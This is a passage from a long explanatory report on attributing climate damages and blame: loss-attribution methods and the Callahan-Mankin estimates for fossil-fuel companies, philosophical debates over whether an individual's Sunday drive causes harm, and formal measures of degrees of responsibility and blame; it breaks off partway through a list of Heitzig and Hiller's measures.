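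Patrick Brown, a climate scientist, objected in 2023 that this method assumes that if the disaster had not happened, no smaller one would have happened instead. The Breakthrough Journal repeats his example of a storm that drops 250 millimetres of rain and does $10 billion of damage. Without warming, it would have dropped 249 millimetres and done $100 million less damage. But if 250 millimetres was practically impossible in the cooler climate, the fraction of attributable risk is close to 1, and the method attributes the full $10 billion to warming.

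The journal belongs to the Breakthrough Institute, where Brown is a senior fellow. The institute has filed a brief supporting the oil companies in a climate case before the US Supreme Court. These ties are a reason to check the journal's account of other people's work, but the example's arithmetic is correct. The estimate of Harvey's cost due to warming also depends heavily on the method. A later analysis estimated how much of Houston's flooding was due to the additional rain, and put the cost attributable to warming at about $13 billion, a fifth of the earlier figure.

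The error from multiplying a loss by the fraction of attributable risk depends on how damage rises with intensity. Suppose a heatwave of 40 degrees costs a town £100 million, the same weather without warming would have reached 38 degrees and cost £70 million, and the probability ratio is 20. The fraction of attributable risk is then 0.95, which gives £95 million as the loss due to warming, but the town is only £30 million worse off. Suppose instead that the whole loss occurs because the town's power station fails above 39 degrees. At 38 degrees the town would have lost nothing, so warming cost it the full £100 million, and £95 million is a good approximation.

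The fraction leaves out losses from milder events even when it is used to measure losses over many years rather than in one disaster. If a town used to have one 40-degree heatwave a century and now has 20, then 19 of them are extra. But in the cooler climate, some of those 19 summers would have had 38-degree heatwaves instead, at £70 million each. The fraction is a reasonable guide to cost only where milder events do little damage, but most houses, crops and people have no single sharp threshold for damage.

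### Pricing one company's heat

Callahan and Mankin avoid the fraction of attributable risk because harm to people often depends on how intense an event is. They calculate how much cooler each region would have been without a company's emissions, and then how much richer. Their study covers 111 companies, including state-owned ones but not nation states such as the Soviet Union, and counts losses from 1991 to 2020. It has three steps:

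1. **Emissions to global temperature.** They ran FaIR 1,001 times with all historical emissions and 1,001 times without each company's carbon dioxide and methane, using emissions from the Carbon Majors database. Chevron's emissions account for about 0.025 degrees of the warming by 2020.
2. **Global temperature to local heat.** They used 80 simulations from eight full climate models to estimate how much hotter the five hottest days of the year become in each region for every degree of global warming. These regions are about the size of an American state or a Canadian province.
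3. **Local heat to income.** They used a *damage function*, a formula that relates heat to economic growth. They estimated it from regional data for 1979 to 2016, comparing hotter and cooler years within the same region and removing shocks that affected the whole world in a given year.

In the damage function, an extra degree on the five hottest days lowers growth in income per head by more than 1 percentage point in tropical regions. Regions with an average temperature below about 14 degrees lose little or even gain. The losses are temporary, since growth picks up again within two or three years as people return to work and farmers replant. Callahan and Mankin allow for this recovery.

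They drew 10,000 random combinations of the uncertain quantities and calculated the losses for each. The average loss attributable to Chevron was $1.98 trillion, with a 90% range of $791 billion to $3.6 trillion. The averages for Saudi Aramco and Gazprom were slightly higher, at $2.05 trillion and $2 trillion. All 111 companies together cost the world economy $28 trillion, with a range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion.

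Total losses rise almost in proportion to emissions, although not every step is linear. Each additional 1% of the world's carbon dioxide and methane emissions since 1850 adds about $834 billion in losses. Adding up the losses calculated separately for each of the five largest companies therefore gives roughly the same total as removing all five at once, about $9 trillion. So choosing between all-but-one and proportional shares makes little difference here, unlike in the lake example.

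The start date matters more. An emitter responsible for 5% of emissions since 1850 caused $4.2 trillion of losses. A 5% share of emissions since 1977, when ExxonMobil first made a successful projection of global warming, caused $3.3 trillion, and a 5% share since 1990 caused $2.5 trillion. Callahan and Mankin leave the choice of date to courts and policymakers.

The estimates become much less certain for individual heatwaves:

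| Heatwave | Loss attributed to Chevron | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| India, 1998 | $1.9 billion | $0.3 billion to $4.7 billion |
| France, 2003 | $3.0 billion | $0.05 billion to $7.1 billion |
| Russia, 2010 | $2.8 billion | a gain of $1.0 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion |
| United States, 2012 | $28.8 billion | $4 billion to $61 billion |

For Russia, the range includes no economic harm from Chevron's emissions. Each figure also relies on the average response across many regions and years, not on records of what a particular heatwave did to farms and factories. Callahan and Mankin acknowledge that any one region or year will differ somewhat from that average.

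Even the global range may be too narrow. It includes uncertainty about the damage function's parameters, but not about its form. For a region with a given average temperature, a second extra degree on the hottest days reduces growth in the formula by as much as the first. Brown similarly criticizes methods that assume damage rises in proportion to intensity. Callahan and Mankin can answer this criticism better than most because they estimated the relationship from economic data, but the data do not prove that it has the same form everywhere.

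In *Extreme Event Impact Attribution (EEIA) Workshop*, the economist Ilan Noy (2025) asks whether universal damage functions are even plausible. Noy has done this kind of work himself, as one of the researchers who produced the $67 billion estimate for Harvey.

One such choice, how to treat average temperatures, affects whether some regions gain or lose. In the main results, a company's emissions raise both the heat of the hottest days and the average temperature, and the higher average makes the hottest days more damaging. Even cool northern regions then lose a little. If average temperatures stay at their observed values and only the hottest days change, some of these regions gain instead. The largest losses are in the tropics either way.

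In their counterfactual, Callahan and Mankin remove a company's emissions but leave trade, prices and everyone else's emissions unchanged. Rivals do not replace the missing oil, and nobody goes without energy. Callahan and Mankin point out that this could describe a company that produced the same fuel but prevented or removed the emissions. The result measures the harm the emissions did through extreme heat. It does not measure how much better off the world would be if Chevron had never existed, which would also depend on the benefits of its fuel and on what its competitors would have done.

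Noy recommends treating any such calculation as a thought experiment in which the researchers choose the alternative world. He finds it easiest to defend an alternative in which everything except the climate stays the same. That is a sensible baseline for measuring damage, but a statement such as "Chevron caused $1.98 trillion of losses" is incomplete without the baseline.

### How far scientists trust each link

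In July 2026 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *Attribution of Extreme Weather and Climate Events and Their Impacts*, a review of the field by a committee of 14 experts. The review covers the attribution of weather events and the newer work of attributing their effects on health and the economy. It updates an assessment from 2016.

The National Academies' *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026) reports that its committee is most confident about attributing extreme heat, extreme cold and heavy rain over large areas. It is least confident about thunderstorms and tornadoes, which are too small for global climate models to represent. VX News' *VX Excerpt* describes a chart in the report that places droughts, tropical cyclones and wildfires in between. The research on carbon majors therefore began with one of the easiest hazards to attribute,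 and its success with heatwaves does not show that the same methods would work for hailstorms.

Confidence is also higher when different methods agree. In Science 2.0's *How Do Scientists Know Climate Change Made A Heat Wave Worse?* (2026), members of the committee give the example of Hurricane Harvey, where several studies using different approaches broadly agreed that climate change had increased the storm's rainfall. There is much less agreement at the next step, from rainfall to economic loss, where cost estimates for the same storm were $67 billion and $13 billion.

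The Academies call the attribution of losses an emerging area and recommend a common framework, better models and data, and clearer statements of uncertainty. According to the Breakthrough Journal, their report says that multiplying total losses by the fraction of attributable risk is "no longer considered best practice" and likely biases the estimated cost. The journal says the committee prefers to model how damage changes as an event becomes more intense. This criticism does not apply to the fraction as a measure of risk, or to Callahan and Mankin's estimates, which do not use the fraction.

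More generally, statistical models cannot show with certainty that climate change increased the damage from one event by a particular amount, according to slides published by the National Academies. They can show that a conflict became more likely, or that average mortality was probably higher than it would have been without climate change. For a named victim, they can estimate at most a change in the odds or an expected loss.

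The evidence is weakest in many of the places where the estimated losses are greatest. Long weather records are scarce in much of the Global South, and the Academies say that this lowers confidence in attributing events there. Economic records are often missing too. Where Callahan and Mankin lacked regional income figures, they estimated them from national income and satellite measurements of light at night. Many of those gaps are in poor, hot regions, which lose the most from each extra degree under their damage function.

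## Contributions too small to notice

A climate model can show how much cooler the world would be without Chevron's emissions, but one person's emissions are too small to show up in it. Many people conclude that their own actions make no difference to the climate. If they are right, it is unclear how any of them could deserve a share of the blame, even though their emissions together do enormous damage.

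### A Sunday drive

Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, gives the best-known defence of the individual emitter. He imagines taking a fuel-hungry sport utility vehicle out on a sunny Sunday afternoon, purely for fun. Nobody needs the trip, so if an individual's emissions are ever wrong, they should be wrong here. He argues that they are not, in roughly these steps:

1. If the harm from climate change makes the drive wrong, the drive must harm somebody.
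2. The drive is not necessary for that harm, because the climate will change whether or not he goes.
3. The drive is not sufficient for it either, because one car's exhaust would do no damage if nobody else emitted anything.
4. An act that is neither necessary nor sufficient for a harm causes it only if something singles the act out, such as an intention to do harm or the fact that the act is unusual. Driving for fun is common, and the driver means no harm.
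5. So the drive harms nobody, and the harm from climate change does not oblige him to stay at home.

*It's Not My Fault* describes a case in which five people are pushing a car with a passenger inside towards a cliff, and a sixth joins in, although three would be enough to push it over. Sinnott-Armstrong accepts that the sixth person harms the passenger, because this person intends the harm and is doing something unusual.

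This is the weakest step. Intention matters for blame, but it does not change how hard somebody pushes. A sixth person who knew about the passenger but joined in only for the exercise would have applied the same force to the car. Nor is an act excused because it is common, as slavery shows. Sinnott-Armstrong can reply that owning a slave was sufficient for harm, but that reply does not address harms that arise only when many people behave in an ordinary way.

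He also compares the drive to pouring a quart of water, about a litre, into a river that is going to flood because of torrential rain. The quart does not cause the flood. But human-caused warming has no equivalent of the rain, because it comes entirely from contributions like the quart, although some people contribute far more than others.

He grants that it may be morally better not to take the drive, and he thinks citizens have an obligation to press their governments to act. But one letter or vote usually makes no difference either. Tiefensee (2019), in *Why Making No Difference Makes No Moral Difference*, adds that governments could use the same excuse, since no single country's laws will stop climate change.

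Tiefensee reduces the argument to two premises. One is that if an act makes no difference to an outcome, the outcome gives no moral reason against the act. The other is that the drive makes no difference to climate change.

An example by Derek Parfit, which Vance (2025) retells, shows why many philosophers distrust this reasoning. Each of 1,000 torturers turns a dial once, slightly increasing an electric current through a victim. The victim cannot feel the effect of any one turn, but together the turns cause severe pain. If no turn makes a difference, and only acts that make a difference can be wrong, then none of the torturers has done anything wrong, which hardly anyone accepts.

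Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. Sinnott-Armstrong rejects this principle, using the example of an airport where everyone talks so loudly that some passengers miss their flights. He thinks it is not wrong for one more person to talk loudly if the others will do so anyway. This reasoning is much harder to accept when applied to the thousandth torturer than to one more loud talker.

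### Expected harm

One reply is that the drive might make a difference, and that a small chance of a large harm can matter as much as a small harm that is certain. *Expected harm* is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. Barry and Øverland, in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, discuss an example by Shelly Kagan, in which a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25, and the farm kills 25 more. Most purchases change nothing, but one in every 25 leads to 25 deaths. For a customer who does not know how many chickens the butcher has sold, the expected number of deaths is 1/25 × 25 = 1.

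Suppose that every *n* acts trigger *n* units of harm, and that nobody knows where the count stands. One more act has a 1 in *n* chance of being the trigger, so its expected harm is 1/*n* × *n* = 1 unit. This holds for any *n*, because a larger *n* makes the act less likely to trigger harm but increases the harm by the same factor if it does. So a driver cannot excuse himself just by saying that his trip will almost certainly hurt nobody.

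John Nolt divided the harm from all American emissions by the number of Americans and concluded that the average American's lifetime emissions cause the death or serious suffering of one or two future people. Avram Hiller used this result to estimate the harm from the Sunday drive. A 25-mile trip releases about 14 kilograms of greenhouse gases, measured as carbon dioxide, and each kilogram causes an expected 0.43 hours of serious harm. The total is about six hours, which Hiller compares to ruining someone's afternoon.

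Barry and Øverland object that Nolt calculated the average harm per American, not the difference any individual American makes. Even if the average is two deaths, there might be no American whose absence would have saved two people. In the lake example, likewise, the proportional rule assigned factory B a quarter of the loss, although removing its waste would not have saved the fish.

### Buffers

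Kagan's calculation assumes that a customer's purchase is as likely to fall at the trigger point as at any other. Mark Budolfson objects that real systems contain buffers, which can make the chance of hitting the trigger far smaller than 1 in *n*. Voiron and Puumala (2025) cite him for the view that a Sunday drive does no harm even in expectation.

Suppose the butcher has a standing order for 125 chickens a week. He usually sells about 110 and throws the rest away, and he cuts the order to 100 only if he sells fewer than 90. One purchase affects his order only if he sells exactly 90 that week. If the chance of that is 1 in 1,000, the expected effect of a purchase is 25/1,000, or a fortieth of a chicken instead of a whole one. If a customer knew that sales that week were nowhere near 90, buying a chicken would have no expected effect on the order.

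Barry and Øverland argue that shops have an incentive to match their orders to their sales, but no such mechanism keeps emissions close to the amount needed for a particular harm. Total emissions may exceed that amount by so much that one person has only a tiny chance of affecting whether that harm occurs.

In a market, a buffer usually delays the effect of buying less rather than removing it. If a butcher's sales fall from 110 to 105 chickens a week, he throws away five more each week, and he will probably eventually notice and order fewer. If orders follow average sales in the long run, each chicken that customers stop buying saves about one chicken. Budolfson's objection is therefore strongest where suppliers respond slowly or not at all, as when an airline flies a route regardless of how many seats are empty.

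A motorist's exhaust, by contrast, goes straight into the air, where there is no buffer like the butcher's unsold chickens. The land and oceans absorb part of each tonne of carbon dioxide, not everything up to some limit. If the motorist stays at home, other drivers will burn some of the fuel he doesn't buy, as with the forgone barrel of oil. This reduces the expected harm of his drive but doesn't remove it.

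Further emissions can still do harm after warming has passed one threshold, because crops, flood walls and human bodies fail at many different temperatures. Barry and Øverland's objection would work for a single catastrophe whose threshold we had already passed, but not for all the damage that climate change does.

### Harms without a sharp threshold

Julia Nefsky objected to Kagan on different grounds, arguing that some harms have no threshold. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, although removing all of them does. Similarly, there may be no single turn of the dial that makes the victim's pain worse. If so, no torturer has even a small chance of triggering the harm, and the expected harm of each turn is zero.

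*Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020) gives a reply that applies to greenhouse gases. Suppose a large collection of molecules does some harm that a sufficiently small collection would not. If there is a smallest size at which the collection does this harm, the molecule that brings it to that size makes the difference. If the harm instead grows gradually, the molecules must each add a little on average.

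Nefsky could answer that both possibilities assume too much precision, because the victim's pain may not have an exact value at every setting. If it did, and 1,000 turns raised it from 0 to 100, each turn would add 0.1 on average, whether or not the victim noticed. The answer is plausible for pain but much less so for deaths, since a heatwave either kills someone on a given day or does not. The term "global warming" is as vague as "heap", and no single drive turns a world without global warming into one with it, but high temperatures harm people whether or not the term applies.

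*What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* (Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2018) defends the original argument by claiming that warming emerges only from huge quantities of greenhouse gas. It argues that one drive at most makes the harm arrive a fraction of a second earlier.

Physics counts against the claim that warming emerges only from many emissions together. A molecule of carbon dioxide absorbs and re-emits heat however many others there are. Each trillion tonnes causes about 0.45 degrees of warming, so one tonne adds about 0.45 trillionths of a degree. John Broome puts the lifetime emissions of an adult in a rich country at about 800 tonnes, which would add less than half a billionth of a degree, an amount too small to measure but not zero.

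Sinnott-Armstrong would reply that a slightly higher global temperature harms nobody by itself. People suffer from storms, floods and heatwaves, and we cannot trace any of these to his drive. But the drive can have an effect that we cannot trace. So many thresholds lie close together that even a trillionth of a degree has some chance of crossing one somewhere, and that chance is enough for expected harm. Weather is also chaotic, so the drive may change which storms form decades later and whom they hit. Those changes are as likely to help people as to hurt them, so we can leave them out of the calculation, but the slight shift towards more heat still counts.

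So the expected-harm reply survives both objections, at least for the climate. It does not show that every pleasure drive is wrong, because the benefit might outweigh the harm. If Nolt's estimate were 100 times too high, somebody would lose less than four minutes because of the Sunday drive. That loss would still count against the drive, but a good afternoon out could easily outweigh it.

### Reasons that do not depend on making a difference

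Many of us would condemn the torturers even if we were certain that no single turn of the dial made a difference. Several philosophers therefore reject the premise that an outcome counts against an act only if the act made a difference to it.

A familiar way to judge a contribution too small to notice is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. The answer depends on how we describe the act. It would be terrible if everyone drove for fun, but not if everyone drove for fun only when it made no difference. We could rule out descriptions like the second, but then we would have to ignore what other people are actually doing, which often matters. Barry and Øverland borrow Jonathan Glover's example of someone who arms himself because everyone around him is heavily armed, although he would not want everyone to be. Sinnott-Armstrong notes that it would be a disaster if nobody had children,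 but a person who chooses not to have any does nothing wrong.

**Helping.** Nefsky holds that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to whether it occurs. To help, the act must play a non-superfluous part in causing the outcome. For example, a candidate who wins by 1,000 votes would have won without any particular supporter's vote, but if all her supporters had stayed at home for that reason, she would have lost. As long as she might still lose for lack of votes, each supporter can help by voting. Similarly, the world may fail to limit warming because too few people cut their emissions, so a driver can help to limit it by staying at home.

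Tiefensee objects that this adds a new property, helping, to the ordinary idea of causation. The addition seems minor, because we already distinguish a voter who helped a candidate to win from one whose ballot arrived a day late. The account's main limitation is that it explains why a driver should stay at home next Sunday, but not what he owes for drives he has already taken.

**Complicity.** Christopher Kutz rejects what he calls the *individual difference principle*, under which I am accountable for a harm only if my actions affected whether it occurred. He thinks people can also be accountable because they intentionally took part in a collective project. This explains why we blame the torturers if they were working together. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong similarly hold that all 23 senators who stabbed Julius Caesar were responsible, even if 22 stabs would have killed him, because they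 conspired to kill him and intended his death.

Motorists have no such plan, so Kutz's principle does not make them complicit in climate change unless they intend to take part in causing it. It applies more easily to companies that work together to delay climate policy, since they share a project even if none of them could have delayed the policy alone.

*Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms* uses a looser idea of a group, based on Elizabeth Cripps's work, and concludes that individuals should do everything they can to renounce their membership, for instance by cutting their emissions. But almost nobody can leave the group of emitters altogether, because people still have to eat and heat their homes.

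### One of more than enough

Other accounts treat the drive as a case of overdetermination. Barry and Øverland imagine Robinson, who lives on a small island in a lake. Tom and 50 other people shovel garden waste into the lake until the water covers the island and Robinson drowns. Forty loads would have been enough, so Tom's load made no difference.

According to Barry and Øverland, Tom's reason to refrain depends on how bad the outcome is and on the probability that his load will be among those that flood the island. If the 51 people take turns and Tom does not know his place in the order, this probability is 40/51, or about 78%. If 15 loads were enough, the probability would be 29%, and his reason would be weaker. If Robinson had already drowned when Tom arrived, Tom would have no such reason.

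They consider this reason weaker than the one Tom would have if Robinson's life depended on him alone. Tom may shovel in the waste if that is the only way to save another person from drowning, but not merely to help Alice tidy her garden. If he had to dump the waste to dig up precious stones, he should share the proceeds with Robinson's relatives. The people whose loads caused the flooding owe compensation, or all 51 owe it equally if nobody can tell whose loads did.

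Someone who thinks Tom has done nothing wrong also has to explain how he differs from a bystander. Suppose Robinson could still save himself, but only by placing a heavy burden on somebody else. It seems fairer to place it on the 51 shovellers than on a passer-by.

The account fits the lake better than the atmosphere, where gases from all emitters mix and trap heat together, more as if all 51 people shoveled at the same moment. Barry and Øverland think that everyone would contribute in that case, with 78% of each load causing the flood. By that reasoning, everyone whose gases are in the air contributes to the next heatwave, and a driver is no less likely to be among those who caused it because there are many other emitters.

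Tiefensee instead relies on Mackie's account of causation, which works much like NESS. In her example, 30 units of carbon dioxide trigger climate change, and four drivers emit 55 units between them. No single driver is necessary, because any three of them emit at least 35 units. The minimal sufficient sets are Philip with any one of the other drivers, and the other three together. This report adds the Shapley shares for comparison.

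| Driver | Units emitted | Sets of two | Sets of three | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philip | 20 | 3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Elizabeth | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Charles | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Harry | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |

Charles says his driving makes no difference, because Philip and Elizabeth would be enough without him. Tiefensee replies that it is arbitrary to pick the set of Philip and Elizabeth over one that includes Charles, since the sets differ only in who belongs to them. So either all four drivers are responsible or none is. If only Charles and Philip had driven, both would clearly have been responsible, and it would be strange if they escaped responsibility because Elizabeth and Harry drove too. Tiefensee concludes that all four are responsible, and that a driver who belongs to more sets, or to smaller ones, bears more responsibility. This ranks Philip first, but it ranks Elizabeth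 equal with Charles, although she emits 50% more than he does.

In *Causal Structure of Climate Change and Distribution of Backward-Looking Responsibility*, Voiron (2025) argues that it is a "pie fallacy" to treat responsibility as a fixed quantity to be divided among people. Every emitter passes the NESS test, so each can be fully, though not solely, responsible for the harm. This is plausible when two people shoot a third, but hard to believe of a heatwave with billions of contributors, since someone who boiled a kettle could then be as fully responsible as the owner of an airline. Avoiding that result would require weighing something besides causation, such as fault.

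Tiefensee's and Voiron's arguments both depend on sets of emissions that would be too small to cause the harm without one person's contribution. If Nefsky is right that some harms have no sharp threshold, no such sets exist for those harms. If there is a sharp threshold, a driver who does not know where the total stands has some chance of crossing it, so the expected-harm reply already applies. The two arguments therefore add most when people know that the total is far past the threshold, as Tom does.

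### One person's effect on a heatwave

Lott, Ciavarella and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the contribution of an individual to making extreme weather events more likely*, estimated how much individual people raised the odds of a real event. They chose a heatwave in eastern China in the summer of 2018, which cost fish farms and other aquaculture 6.87 billion yuan. The calculation had four steps:

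1. They divided each country's annual carbon emissions equally among its adults, and added up a person's share for each full year of adulthood from 1991 to 2017. They began in 1991 because governments had by then accepted the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.
2. They fitted an extreme-value curve to temperatures from 1961 to 2018, using the highest 30-day average of daily minimum temperatures in each year. The whole curve moves towards higher temperatures in proportion to the world's cumulative emissions.
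3. They used the curve to work out how much less likely the heatwave would have been without one person's emissions. They also worked out how much those emissions would have raised its probability if added to the 1990 total.
4. They expressed the change as a fraction of the heatwave's probability and multiplied it by the 6.87 billion yuan.

The two comparisons in step 3, all-but-one and add-one-to-none, differ by less than 5% for a single person. The table gives the midpoint.

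| Citizen of | Carbon emitted, age 25 | Cost, age 25 | Carbon emitted, age 46 or over | Cost, age 46 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 10 tonnes | 0.7 yuan | 55 tonnes | 4.1 yuan |
| China | 14 tonnes | 1.1 yuan | 41 tonnes | 3.1 yuan |
| Russia | 24 tonnes | 1.7 yuan | 110 tonnes | 8.2 yuan |
| United States | 37 tonnes | 2.7 yuan | 192 tonnes | 14.3 yuan |

The costs range from 0.53 yuan for the youngest Swede to 18.10 yuan for the oldest American when the uncertainty in the fitted curve is included. Dividing the older American's 14.3 yuan by the total loss gives the change in the odds, which is about two billionths of the heatwave's probability. At the same rate, the 25-mile Sunday drive would cost about 0.0003 yuan.

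If everyone received a bill like these for emissions since 1991, the bills would total more than 14 billion yuan, over twice the entire loss. Lott and colleagues attribute 88% of the heatwave's probability to those emissions, which means that they made the heatwave about eight times more likely. Suppose three equal emitters had each doubled the probability. Together they would account for seven eighths of it, but removing any one of them would halve it, so each would be billed for half the loss, and the three bills would total one and a half times the loss. With billions of small emitters, the total rises to about 2.1 times the loss. Dividing the 6.1 billion yuan attributable to emissions since 1991 in proportion to each person's carbon would instead lower the older American's bill from 14.3 yuan to about 6.

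The bills have other limits. Multiplying a fraction of probability by the cost of a disaster can overstate the damage, as it did for Hurricane Harvey. Dividing emissions equally among adults charges a cyclist as much as the owner of a private jet. Lott and colleagues present the figures as a demonstration, not a policy recommendation, and suggest that people might use such estimates to decide how much to give to charities that help communities prepare for disasters.

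The study does not refute Sinnott-Armstrong either. The effect of 192 tonnes of carbon is too small to detect in any record of 58 summers. Lott and colleagues assume that the odds follow a smooth curve as cumulative emissions change, and they estimate one person's effect from that curve. If that assumption is right, everyone's emissions alter the odds, and the study shows by roughly how much.

### Blame or only a reason to act

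The accounts differ in what they imply for the Sunday driver:

| Account | Reason to stay at home | Share of blame for harm already done |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Yes, in proportion to emissions | Only for taking a risk |
| Helping (Nefsky) | Yes, while it can still help | No |
| Complicity (Kutz) | Only if he would be joining a shared project | Yes, if he joined one |
| Barry and Øverland | Yes, though a weaker one than if the harm depended on him | Yes, and he may owe compensation |
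| Tiefensee | Yes | Yes, more if he is in more or smaller sets |
| Voiron | Implied | Yes, possibly in full |

Under the expected-harm account, two people who take identical drives deserve the same criticism even if only one drive happens to trigger a death, just as two drunk drivers do when only one hits a pedestrian. We can blame both people for the risk they took, but the account gives no way to divide responsibility for a particular heatwave between them.

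Barry and Øverland, Tiefensee and Voiron do connect the driver to the harm, which gives us grounds to hold him responsible for part of what has already happened. Lott and colleagues calculate shares of a cost without judging fault. An older American could owe a few yuan for the heatwave without deserving blame, just as a husband may have to pay his wife's debts.

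## From causing harm to deserving blame

An agent can cause a harm without deserving blame for it. In Jamieson's example, Jack has a seizure and breaks Jill's model aeroplane. Jack caused the damage, but he had no control over his movements. Besides control, most accounts of blame require knowledge and an acceptable alternative. We do not blame a doctor for a side effect that nobody had yet discovered, though we might blame her for one she could easily have looked up. If you could have prevented an accident only by giving up your own life, few people would blame you for letting it happen.

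An agent can meet these conditions to a greater or lesser degree. A coal company knew less in 1955 than in 1995, and a family that heats its home with coal may have an alternative, but an expensive one. Several researchers have therefore tried to measure blame on a scale instead of judging each agent guilty or innocent.

### What the agent believed

Chockler and Halpern begin with the degree of responsibility, which measures how close an agent came to being decisive. Their *degree of blame* is the average of that number over all the situations the agent thought possible before acting, weighted by how probable the agent thought each one was:

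blame = Σ (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)

In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and kill him. Only one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The man with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0. But if each man thought he had a 1 in 10 chance of holding the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

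For the lake, suppose factory B's manager has to decide whether to discharge 30 units before she knows what A and C will do. She considers three situations:

| Discharges from A and C | Her estimate of the probability | Do the fish die if B discharges 30? | B's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 30 | 0.5 | Yes | 1/2 |
| 60 and 0 | 0.2 | Yes | 1 |
| 0 and 30 | 0.3 | No | 0 |

Her degree of blame is 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.45. If she had believed that the waste was harmless, her degree of blame would be 0, even though her factory would have made the same causal contribution.

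If blame depends only on what an agent believed when acting, a marksman who convinced himself that he had a blank would bear no blame, even if he fired the fatal shot. Chockler and Halpern therefore allow us to use the beliefs an agent should have had. If the medical literature described a drug's danger to patients with high blood pressure, a lawyer can argue that the doctor should have known about it and measured the patient's blood pressure. We could also use what the agent believed after the event, when the doctor will probably think it more likely that the drug caused the harm. Different legal theories have used each of these three sets of beliefs.

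Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definition leaves out intentions and alternative actions. They accept that President Truman was partly responsible and to blame, in their sense, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But to decide whether dropping the bombs was morally wrong, we would also have to consider what else he could have done and what would have happened if he had.

### What the alternative would have cost

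Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner brought alternatives into the calculation in 2018. In the slightly simplified version that Friedenberg and Halpern use, an agent's blame relative to one alternative is:

blame = δ × (N − c) / N

Here δ is how much more likely the agent thought the harm was with the actual act than with the alternative, and *c* is the extra cost of the alternative. *N* is a number larger than any of the costs that determines how much cost matters. We calculate the result for every alternative and take the highest.

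B's manager thought the fish had a 0.7 chance of dying if she discharged the waste and a 0.5 chance if she did not, so δ is 0.2. If *N* is £100,000, her blame is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 if storing the waste would have cost £20,000, and 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 if it would have cost £95,000.

The result is lower than 0.45 partly because of the cost, but mostly because δ ignores the situation in which A and C would have killed the fish without her. The formula also has no natural value for *N*. With an *N* of £1 million, the £20,000 would hardly count as an excuse, so someone has to decide how much it should count.

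### The price of an agreement

Under this formula, each of the 100 fishermen who overfished has almost no blame, so Friedenberg and Halpern apply a similar formula to the group. They compare what was likely to happen as things stood with what the group could have brought about by coordinating, rather than comparing two acts. The cost includes everything needed to coordinate, such as sensors on the boats or a campaign for a legal limit, and whatever each fisherman then does. The group's blame depends on whether the fishermen could have taken these steps and at what cost, not on whether they wanted to.

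Suppose the fish had a 99% chance of dying out without an agreement and a 19% chance with sensors and fines. If the sensors and fines would have cost a quarter of *N*, the group's blame is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

Friedenberg and Halpern divide the group's blame using the Shapley value, which averages the blame each member adds over every order in which the group could form. They justify it with three conditions: efficiency, symmetry and *strong monotonicity*. Strong monotonicity means that if a member adds at least as much to the blame of every possible group in one case as in another, that member must get at least as much blame in the first case. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies all three conditions.

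If the fishermen are all alike, each gets 0.6/100 = 0.006. This share is above zero, but it depends on how many fishermen there are. If 1,000 identical fishermen had the same group blame, each would get a tenth as much for the same behavior. The Shapley value gave the same odd result for people who shoot a victim together.

Friedenberg and Halpern work through a case in which the members differ. A committee of seven votes on a bill that everyone thinks should pass and that needs four votes. Members 1 to 5 vote no, perhaps to please their constituents, and the bill fails. Member 1 had thought that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also thought that any *n* members could raise everyone's chance by 5*n* percentage points through social pressure, at a cost of 100*n*, and that changing her own vote would cost her another 2,000. The table shows how the results change with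 a member's beliefs or vote:

| Member | Difference from member 1 | Blame of the whole committee | Her own blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2 | Changing her vote would cost 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | Pressure adds only 3*n* points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 4 | Pressure costs 150*n* | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| 5 | Others had a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| 6 | She voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

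We can check the first row. If member 1 votes no, the bill needs at least four yes votes from the other six, and by her estimates it has a 46% chance of failing. If all seven apply pressure, each of the six has a 95% chance of voting yes, and the chance of failure drops to 0.2%. So δ is 0.453 and the cost is 700, which gives 0.390 if *N* is about 5,000.

Member 3 is slightly more to blame than member 1, although by her estimates the committee is less to blame. Pressure would have achieved less, so her own vote mattered more. Member 6 voted the right way but is still a little to blame, because she could have helped persuade the others.

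The committee's blame for one failed vote ranges from 0.157 to 0.560, depending on whose beliefs we use. Friedenberg and Halpern leave that choice open, but suggest we could use society's view of what a reasonable person would believe. We would probably have to use that standard for climate negotiations, because otherwise a government could reduce its blame by doubting that any treaty would work.

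A government can also make coordination harder by obstructing negotiations for years. The formula then assigns less blame for the emissions that follow, even to that government. We could avoid this by judging the obstruction as an earlier act, but the definition allows each agent only one act.

### Known risks and unknown odds

Heitzig and Hiller use a decision tree to represent a series of acts. At some branching points an agent chooses, and the tree records which of these points the agent cannot tell apart. At others the outcome is random, with known probabilities. A third kind represents *ambiguity*, where we can list the possibilities but have no good basis for giving them probabilities. Ambiguity points are useful in climate science, where an estimate is often a range of probabilities. For example, we can represent a 35% to 50% chance of passing a temperature limit by an ambiguity point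 with one branch for each end of the range, each followed by a chance event with that probability.

Heitzig and Hiller treat other people's choices as ambiguous too. The fisherman cannot excuse himself by pointing to how likely it was that ten others would overfish. They call this sort of excuse "dodging" and design their measures to limit it.

They propose four main measures of backward-looking responsibility, all in units of probability:

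- **Guaranteed probability** measures how much the act raised the probability of harm in the best case.
- **Worst-case probability** measures how much the act raised the lowest probability of harm that the agent could be sure of not exceeding.
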